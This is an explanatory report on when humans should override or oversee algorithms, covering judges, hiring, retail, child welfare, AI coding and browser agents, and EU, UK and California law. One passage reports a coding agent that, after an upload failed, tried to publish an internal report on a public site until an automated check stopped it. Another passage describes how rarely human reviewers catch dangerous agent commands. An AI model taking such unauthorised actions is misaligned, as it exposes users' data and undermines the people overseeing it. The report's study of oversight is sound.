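Evidence that some judges beat the algorithm is weaker. An estimated 10% of judges do, but the margin of error runs from about zero to 22%. Differences between judges seem to be real, since those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise). To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues compared judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others. They label the second group "high-skill", but it may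 well include some judges who did worse than the algorithm.

High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for similar defendants. The difference in skill seems to come from how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the high-skill judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the low-skill judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The low-skill judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Years of experience did not predict skill, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

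### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Half of the workers in these jobs leave within about 99 days, so the firms wanted people who would stay. Employees hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

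The firms never learned how long rejected applicants would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers instead of individual overrides. Managers who overrule the test more often should make better hires if they do so only when they know something useful, and worse hires if they do so because of bias or mistakes.

Hoffman and colleagues measured how often managers overruled the test by counting every pair in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and passed over a higher-rated one, then dividing by the largest possible number of such pairs. Suppose four higher-rated "greens" and three lower-rated "yellows" apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. She has made two exceptions, because she hired the yellow ahead of two greens. Hiring all three yellows ahead of all four greens would have made 12 exceptions, so her exception rate is 2/12,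 or 17%. Dividing by the maximum makes the rate comparable between managers who face different applicants. The average rate in the data was 22%.

Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often, by one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points), hired people who stayed for about 6% less time. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at a location where managers overruled it at an average rate, but by about 9% where that rate was one standard deviation higher.

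Hoffman and colleagues checked six firms that recorded output per hour and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. They were testing whether managers had accepted workers who would leave sooner in exchange for higher productivity.

A more serious difficulty is that the data did not include job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow, the data would appear to show an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Among applicants whom managers passed over but hired in a later month, greens stayed 14% longer and yellows 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. However, managers did eventually choose these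 applicants, so they may have been better than those who were never hired.

The study compares managers who often overruled the test with managers who did so less often. None of the firms removed discretion altogether, so the study does not show that firms should ban exceptions. Some managers may have had good reasons for the few exceptions they made.

### Merchants who changed stock decisions and forecasts

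*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* reports that merchants' overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall in the car-parts experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite. The overrides may have helped with growth-stage products because a new product has little sales history for the tool to learn from, so a merchant's market knowledge adds more.

A later experiment at a car parts chain found the opposite on average. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, which raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. New products can't explain the difference, since only 521 of the 17,476 products in the study's web appendix were in the growth stage.

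Merchants in the later experiment changed the algorithm's inputs, and the algorithm still did the calculation. A merchant who knows that a garage chain is about to open nearby can raise the demand forecast without working out how many parts each shop should stock. This would limit the damage from poor calculation while keeping the benefit of her knowledge. But neither experiment compared changing inputs with changing outputs, and the two may also have differed in their merchants, products and tools.

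Kesavan and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily bring more profit. For example, suppose customers will want 10 of a part that earns $50 if it sells and costs $5 to keep if it doesn't. A forecast of 8 is off by 2 and loses two sales, or $100. A forecast of 14 is off by 4 but costs only $20 in unsold stock. A merchant who raises the forecast from 8 to 14 therefore makes it less accurate but earns the shop $80 more. An organisation that judged such overrides by their average error would wrongly stop them.

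### Call workers who saw the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the authorities will remove a child from home or that someone will report the family again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

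Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores, mainly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Introducing such errors deliberately for an experiment would have been unethical. The errors also let researchers get around the selection problem, because they can compare cases in which workers saw the same score but the correct scores differed.

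Where the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. If they had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated both groups equally often. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

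Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear sign of discounting overestimates. The supervisor rule may have contributed, because it made rejecting a high score more trouble than rejecting a low one. Many errors were also small, so the mislabelled cases had often missed the threshold only narrowly.

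De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers could still hear the call and look up the family's records, where the correct information remained. These workers had also learned to make such decisions before the tool existed, and workers hired later might rely on it more. The tool showed no reasons for its score, which may have encouraged workers to examine the records themselves. Seeing the false zeros, however, might have helped them discover the fault.

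Workers could have produced these results without knowing that anything was wrong with the tool. Someone who weighs the score alongside the call and the records will investigate more of the cases whose scores are too low, because the other evidence looks worse. This habit helps protect against a faulty tool, but it could make decisions worse when the tool is working properly.

The comparison also takes the corrected score as the standard, but that score is only a prediction. Social workers' decisions after an investigation offer a partial check. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, and for 15% of the rest. But this check has the selection problem again, since no one visited the families whom call workers had screened out.

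The tool seems to have improved decisions. Workers still investigated around 45% of calls, but the share of investigations that led to neither a new case nor a link to an existing one fell from 63% to 56%. The study therefore doesn't show that people should ignore the score, or that they would beat a tool without faults.

Override rights can act as insurance against such faults. Suppose review lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point while a system works and raises it by 10 points while it is broken. Review is then worth having if the system is broken more than about 9% of the time. Faults are probably rarer than that in most systems, but a broken system can do much more harm than this example assumes. An organisation could find this particular kind of fault more cheaply by comparing live inputs with recalculated ones, as the researchers did afterwards, and could do so alongside human review.

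Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention two similar faults in retail. An algorithm priced a textbook at $23 million, and another failure put thousands of products on sale for £0.01, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000. A person would have caught either mistake at a glance, but a rule that blocked absurd prices would also have caught them.

### Managers who assigned cases in Peru

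*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment on full delegation to an algorithm at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Analysts randomly received a list of cases chosen by either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower for analysts with the algorithm's list, possibly because managers knew which analysts could handle which cases.

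The agency also gave randomly chosen cases a suggested completion date, which raised timely completion by about 4 points. Automation therefore helped when it supported analysts, who remained in charge of their work, but did harm when it replaced the managers. However, the two changes concerned different tasks, and a better assignment algorithm might have matched the managers. Timely completion is also only one measure of good enforcement.

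### Whether staff follow advice at work

In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi tested whether workers at a Japanese drinks vending machine business would follow an algorithm's advice about which products to stock. On average, they were reluctant to follow it, even though they earned more if sales rose. They said the main reason was the extra work, according to a summary from HKUST (2022), a university in Hong Kong.

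Low uptake of this kind need not be algorithm aversion. A worker might believe the advice would raise sales and still think the extra income wasn't worth the time needed to change the products in a machine. Showing her that the algorithm is accurate would not help, but making the change easier or paying more for it might. Laboratory experiments miss this reason almost completely, because following advice in them takes no more effort than ignoring it.

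Workers became more willing to follow the algorithm's advice once it used their own forecasts. Like Kesavan and colleagues' merchants, they could contribute what they knew without changing the algorithm's output. This raised uptake in the vending experiment and profit in the car-parts experiment. No study here measured both, so it remains uncertain whether one design can raise both.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used data from seven clearance sales to study a tool that recommended price cuts to managers at the fashion retailer Zara, as IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* explains. Giving managers easily understood feedback on revenue increased adherence among those who had most often ignored the tool, according to IESE Business School. Managers for countries where Zara owned the shops had already begun to take this information into account, and UCLA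 Anderson Review reports that their adherence rose only slightly. Zara changed the display but not how the tool calculated its prices. Showing revenue is safer than simply urging managers to comply, because it directs their attention to the company's goal and gives them a reason to depart from a recommendation that seems likely to lose money.

Recommendations can also influence decisions independently of the information they contain. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge may find it easier to release someone if she can later point to a recommendation. Displaying only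 a risk score would remove this effect, for better or worse.

### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The table compares the studies that measured the results of discretion.

| Who had discretion | What was at stake | What they could know that the system didn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | Defendants' liberty, missed court dates and new offences | Details of the charges, signs of mental illness | Misconduct 2.4 points higher than under the algorithm |
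| Hiring managers | How long new staff stayed | Interviews and CVs | Shorter stays where managers made more exceptions |
| Merchants overriding a tool | Profit | Perhaps the market for new products | Profitability 5.77% lower |
| Merchants changing forecasts | Profit | Perhaps expected changes in demand | Profitability 4.92% higher |
| Child welfare call workers | Children's safety, unnecessary investigations | The call and the correct records | Many scores that were too low did not mislead them |
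| Case managers in Peru | Timely enforcement | Perhaps analysts' strengths | 5 points more cases on time than under the algorithm |

High stakes don't guarantee good overrides, since both the judges and the call workers made decisions that could change someone's life. Private information doesn't guarantee them either. Hiring managers met applicants whom the test assessed only by questionnaire, yet the managers who relied more on their own judgment chose people who left sooner. The call workers' information was unusually valuable because it replaced data that the tool had lost. If the tool had been working, the records would have added much less to the data it already had, as in Amin and colleagues' theory of overlapping evidence.

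Staff also need to find out whether their overrides were right. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to notice their mistakes. A bail judge never learns whether a defendant she detained would have returned to court, but she may well hear about one she released who committed a violent crime. A judge who learns mainly from releases that went wrong could become too cautious without getting any better at judging which defendants are risky.

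Rewards and scrutiny did not reliably improve how staff used advice. Vending workers resisted it even though they were paid for sales. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that shortly before facing a competitive election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Public pressure therefore raised adherence without making decisions more accurate, perhaps because voters notice a released defendant who commits a crime more than one who is jailed needlessly.

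In their earlier paper, Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled decision-makers and, where that fails, constraining the least skilled. A court could train judges to consider a defendant's finances when setting bail, as the better judges said they did. Restricting overrides to the best judges would be harder because, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the study's estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably who was better than the algorithm.

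## How much authority users give AI agents

The judges, managers and merchants in these records mostly reviewed one recommendation at a time. An AI agent instead uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take a series of actions towards a goal that a person has set. Booking a trip might involve dozens of searches, clicks and form entries before the agent pays for anything. The designer therefore also has to decide at which points in the series a person can step in.

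### Approving actions, plans or results

An agent can ask for approval before every action, present a plan and ask once, or finish the work and leave the person to check it. Approving every action gives the person the most chances to stop a mistake, but it takes the most time, and single actions can be hard to judge. For example, a command that deletes a folder may remove unneeded files or a week's work. A plan makes the purpose clearer, but the agent may run into something the plan didn't cover. Checking the finished work shows what the agent did, but by then the person may not be able to undo it.

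Errors also build up over a chain of actions. If each action has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a chain of 10 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a chain of 100 about 63%. Agents can repair some of their own mistakes, but high accuracy per action is still weak evidence that the whole task will turn out right.

How much an agent may do alone is separate from how much it can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, acts on its own once the user has started it.

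### How users supervise a coding agent

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software. By default, it used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did this in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for new users.

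Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users move from being a human in the loop to a human on the loop as they gain experience. But only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had enough help. A higher interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that people are catching more mistakes.

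The experienced users were heavy users, who may also have been more willing to delegate from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that some of the change may come from users adjusting a default setting to suit themselves.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A language model classified the actions using only the recorded exchanges, so any checks made elsewhere were not counted.

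Users can also exercise control when the agent asks them questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This resembles selective automation, and it works only if the agent recognises which decisions are doubtful. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

Users mostly decide what to do and let the agent decide how to do it. In about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The agent took about 10 actions per user message on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 5 for users who seemed to be novices at the task and 12 for those who seemed to be experts.

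Experts may have good reason to delegate more. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by clear evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. However, a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so it may have rated some users as more expert because their sessions went well.

### Whether users read what they approve

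Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A rejection rate this low can't show whether they read the requests. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Users can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, but the higher rate also suggests that they think harder about plans.

To test how well people review single requests, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

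Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default, which it did for most individual and team plans in August 2026. The testers had little to lose by approving commands because they weren't working on their own code. People protecting their own files would probably catch more dangerous commands. Low stakes don't explain the drop during a session as easily, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check or the testers would have blocked harmless ones.

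Too many permission requests can also lead people to give up control altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began with these requests switched off. In the forecasting experiments, a small amount of control made people more willing to use a model, but they could freely ignore that control, whereas a permission request stops the work until the user responds.

### What people hand to a browser agent

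In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of tasks, using records of hundreds of millions of Comet queries from millions of users between 9 July and 22 October 2025. They counted a query as agentic if the assistant took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email, but not if it only searched the web.

The heaviest users were early adopters. Comet opened first to people on a waiting list and subscribers paying $200 a month, then to those paying $20, and in October to everyone. The first group made up 4.3% of users but 18.9% of agentic queries, and its average member made nine times as many of these queries as someone who joined in October. Digital technology workers made up 28% of the agent's users, and use per head was higher in richer countries.

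Personal use accounted for 55% of agentic queries, work for 30% and education for 16%. Help with course exercises was the most common task, at 9%. Six of the ten most common tasks were searching for or summarising information, and none was making a purchase. Mistakes in much of the delegated work would therefore have done little harm, but the ten also included editing documents and managing account settings.

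The logs record what people asked for, but not how much authority they meant to give. Someone may delegate a whole task or only one step of it, and Yang and colleagues warn against using their results to judge which is more common. They did not measure whether users checked the agent's work or whether it was correct. Their sample excludes business accounts, private browsing and people who had refused to let Perplexity train models on their data, who may well be more cautious about delegating. Five of the six authors worked at Perplexity.

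Other usage data have similar limits. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that existing studies concentrate on US-based platforms. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex agent, analyses individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own workers separately. These workers have no AI usage limits, so their habits are a poor guide to current use at other companies.

### When output grows faster than review

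Programmers usually have a colleague review their changes to shared code before merging them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 submitted changes. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

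| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of changes merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers submitted 2.09 times as many changes as before. Not all of this increase came from AI, and the size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it. He et al.'s main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

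The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. That left about twice as many changes per reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, so most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes with no human reviewer rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also grew, the number of these changes rose roughly ninefold.

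He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat, and the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The developers seem to have been busier in general, rather than especially busy repairing mistakes.

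None of this measures accuracy, because nobody compared the code with a correct answer. A merge shows only that a change passed the company's checks, and those checks had become lighter. A reversal happens only if someone notices a fault and undoes the change, so counting reversals leaves out faults that nobody has found or that developers fixed in other ways. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-written more often.

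The reversal rate may have stayed stable because automated review replaced human review well, because human review never caught many faults, or because the faults have not surfaced yet. These explanations have different implications for a company that wants to cut human review. Thoroughly testing a random sample of merged changes, whether or not a person had reviewed them, would help distinguish between the explanations.

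Open-source software shows a similar decline in review, though the evidence is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use. In another sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review.

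### What review costs

The time needed to supervise an agent is

review time = actions per hour × share sent to a person × time per approval

Suppose an agent takes 120 actions an hour, and a person needs 20 seconds to judge an ordinary action, 40 seconds for a doubtful one, a minute for a plan that covers 10 actions, and 10 minutes for an hour's finished work. These figures are invented, except the 10 actions per plan, which is about how many one message sets off in Claude Code.

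| What the person reviews | Reviews per hour | Review time per hour of agent work | Agents one person could supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 120 | 40 minutes | 1 |
| Every plan | 12 | 12 minutes | 5 |
| The finished work | 1 | 10 minutes | 6 |
| The most doubtful 5% of actions | 6 | 4 minutes | 15 |

If a manager gives this person three agents and still expects her to approve every action, she will have 10 seconds to review each one. She can then read less carefully or let the agents wait, but waiting loses some of the speed that justified using them.

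The time she spends on review looks worse when compared with how few harmful actions she stops. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and she catches 13.6% of those, as the paid testers did. Reviewing every action would then take about 41 hours for each harmful action she stops. Suppose instead that a filter sends her 5% of actions, including 80% of the harmful ones. If she is no more alert than before, she needs about 5 hours for each harmful action she stops, but she stops 11% of all harmful actions instead of 13.6%. If the shorter queue lets her catch half of the harmful actions she sees, she needs about 1.4 hours for each and stops 40% of the total.

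The filter still lets 20% of harmful actions through without review, so the designer needs to know how much harm those could do.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Anthropic describes a case from its own use of Claude Code in which, after an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. If the agent had published the report, a measure that counted only whether the upload worked would have scored this as a success. But strangers could have copied the report before anyone took it down, so checking the work afterwards would have been too late.

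Asking for approval is worthwhile when

chance the action is wrong × share of wrong actions the person catches × harm prevented > cost of asking

Suppose the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, so a 20-second approval costs about 33 cents, and she again catches 13.6% of wrong actions. If the agent edits a draft wrongly 5% of the time and each mistake costs $10 to undo, asking for approval saves about 7 cents per edit, which is less than the approval costs. If it publishes something confidential 0.1% of the time and each mistake costs $1 million, asking saves about $136 each time. The agent should therefore ask before publishing, even though it makes far fewer mistakes there and the reviewer is inattentive. A rule that forbids the agent from publishing might be safer still. The calculation leaves out the cost of wrongly blocking good actions, which could matter for edits but would hardly matter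 for publishing.

Whether an action can be undone is separate from how much harm it does. Nobody can unsend an email, but most mistaken emails do little damage. A company may be able to restore a deleted customer database from a backup and still lose a day's sales. Anthropic's severity scale combines the two, running from 0 for a reversible action confined to the user's workspace to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company.

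Irreversible actions seem rare enough for people to examine them properly. In its February study, Anthropic classified 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents as irreversible. At that rate, the agent in the example would take about one an hour, and a person could examine it for several minutes and still spend less time than approving every action would take. But a model classified each action in isolation, and nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. An agent that sends payments or answers customers would probably take irreversible actions much more often.

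## What surveys and laws say about human decision-makers

Users of AI agents decide how much authority to hand over, but people who apply for a job or a loan usually have no say in whether a person or a system decides. Public opinion and the law can still limit what organisations do.

### What people tell surveys

In December 2022, Pew Research Center surveyed a representative sample of 11,004 American adults. It published the results in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) and *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI in Their Own Health Care* (2023). The table also includes two questions from Pew's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), a survey of 4,594 adults.

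| What the AI or computer program would do | Survey | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make final hiring decisions | 2022 | 71% oppose | 7% favour |
| Review job applications | 2022 | 41% oppose | 28% favour |
| Help the respondent's own healthcare provider diagnose disease and recommend treatment | 2022 | 60% uncomfortable | 39% comfortable |
| Score people who are up for parole | 2018 | 56% unacceptable | 42% acceptable |
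| Score people's finances from many kinds of consumer data | 2018 | 68% unacceptable | 31% acceptable |

The two hiring questions are the most useful here because they differ mainly in who makes the final decision. Opposition was 30 percentage points higher when the AI would make it. The answers to the other questions can't show how opinion varies with the stakes, because the wording varies too. A prisoner has more to lose, but more people objected to the financial score than to the parole score, perhaps because the financial question also raised worries about privacy.

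Concerns about accuracy don't explain all of the resistance to AI in healthcare. Only 27% of respondents thought AI would lead healthcare providers to make more mistakes, while 40% expected fewer. At least a third of respondents were therefore uncomfortable with AI in their own care even though they didn't expect it to increase mistakes.

These surveys are several years old, and opinion may have changed as more people have used AI. No question in the table was directly about whether a person should check an AI's decision.

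### Why people's answers can differ from their choices

People answering a survey can call for a human decision-maker without losing any accuracy, and they can imagine a careful one. In the forecasting experiments, people lost money if they chose a worse forecaster. Sele and Chugunova's participants wanted frequent human monitoring of important algorithms, but two-thirds of their choices under full delegation were for the model. These results aren't necessarily inconsistent, since the participants were forecasting strangers' test scores for a small bonus, which they may not have considered important.

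A survey could measure how much people value human review by stating the error rates. It might ask people to choose between a system that wrongly refuses 5 in 100 good loan applicants and a loan officer who wrongly refuses 8, and then vary the officer's error rate. If most people chose the officer at 8 but not at 15, they would accept at least 3 extra wrong refusals per 100 for human review, but fewer than 10.

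People who use such systems at work might still answer differently. A loan officer cares about errors over hundreds of cases, whereas an applicant faces one decision and may want someone to appeal to if it goes wrong.

### When EU law allows a system to decide alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Full delegation is still lawful if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

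An organisation can't avoid these rules by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes European guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Reviewers need the competence and authority to override the system. Letting them adjust forecasts freely can meet this standard, but limiting adjustments to 2 percentiles probably would not, though that much control persuaded many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants to use a model. Under selective automation, every significant decision that the system makes alone must fall under one of the three exceptions.

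In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU extended Article 22 to some scores that one company calculates and another uses. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor credit score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might get no explanation, because the lender may not know how SCHUFA reached the score. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court considered real authority as well as formal authority. The case involved two separate companies, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a reviewer inside the organisation that runs the system.

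The European Commission has proposed amendments to Article 22, which the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects would move it away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped this change. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft restated the right in an explanatory recital. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 but must still negotiate with the European Parliament, which had yet to adopt its own. The existing article applies until they adopt a new law.

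### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and justice. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the article's term for a possible tendency to rely too much on the output.

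Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop may be enough. But when a system identifies people at a distance, for example from their faces, at least two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An organisation could train its reviewers on automation bias, document the training and still not know whether they notice wrong outputs.

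EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in May 2026 on new fixed dates that give organisations more time to prepare than the Act originally did, according to Digital Policy Alert. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

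### California and the United Kingdom

California has a narrower law on firing and discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline an employee. If they rely primarily on its output, a person must corroborate the decision, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The employer may not use the output for the decision if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also notify the employee in writing, and the employee can request a description of the data about them that the system used.

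This works much like an approve-or-veto rule, but only for decisions against employees. A reviewer can block a firing that the system recommends, but nobody has to review the employees for whom it recommends no action. A mistaken veto may cost the employer money, but nobody loses a job because of it.

The law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the output. If a system has wrongly recorded absences, rereading its log will appear to confirm the mistake, which is the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe. Other evidence the law allows, such as work samples and witness interviews, would be a better check.

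Much depends on "primarily", which the law does not define, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. Once someone shows that an employer used a system for such a decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is only $500 per violation, although plaintiffs can also seek punitive damages.

Employers can still use automated systems to hire and promote people without following these rules. An earlier bill would have covered those decisions and protected independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) quotes his objection that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using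 even "the most innocuous tools". A separate law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

The UK has relaxed the version of Article 22 that it kept after leaving the EU. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally automate significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. A British lender can therefore often use full delegation with a right of appeal where an EU lender would first need one of Article 22's exceptions.

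### Reasons for human review besides accuracy

Some people want human review even if it makes decisions no more accurate, partly so that a person is responsible for them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, considers it reasonable to hold people accountable because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 947, mentions errors and bias but also argues that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans" (quoted in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*).

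Others believe that people have a right to be heard. Green describes a long-standing principle that government decisions should respond to individual circumstances, which is why judges and social workers have discretion. On this view, a family that applies for help is entitled to have someone consider its situation, even if a formula would make fewer mistakes across all families. Green cites Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgment in decisions that involve ethics and context. But he also accepts, citing Huq, that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

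A third concern is due process. Green cites Citron's warning that people often receive no notice of an automated decision and have no real chance to inspect or challenge it. For example, someone who loses a benefit may want to know which record counted against them and show that it is wrong.

Not all of these reasons require a person to review every case. A right to be heard requires someone who will listen before the decision takes effect and can change it. A right to contest a decision can be exercised after it takes effect, so it is compatible with full delegation. The managers who chose the system can be responsible for its decisions whether or not anyone reviews individual cases.

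But appeals help only those who use them. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 people, 20 of them appeal, and a reviewer reverses half of those refusals. The other 90 wrong refusals stand. Green similarly objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that those who ask may wait a long time while the harm continues.

### Whether oversight rules protect poor systems

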